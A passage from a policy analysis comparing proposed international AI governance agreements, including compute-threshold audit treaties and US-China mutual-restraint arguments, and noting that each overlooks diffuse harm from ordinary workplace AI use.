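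Palacio would also apply only light oversight to narrow tools in low-risk settings. This is sensible for most accidents and deliberate attacks, but these tools can cause diffuse harm when thousands of offices use them, for example to sort invoices or answer routine letters. An AI agreement modeled on Paris would also need to collect figures on such ordinary uses, even if nobody tested the individual programs.

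Two other proposals focus on the most advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's threshold, like other fixed compute thresholds, would become less relevant as algorithms improved. Governments might also hesitate to let a network that includes a rival's institute pause their own companies' work.

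Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can combine reporting with verifiable, independently auditable limits on how developers build and release frontier AI. Their companion article in Just Security, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If both governments accepted this, checks would mainly need to reassure them. The plan is weakest if one of them comes to believe a decisive lead is within reach.

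Both proposals would check only the companies that build advanced models, so they would miss employers whose use of AI may cause diffuse harm.
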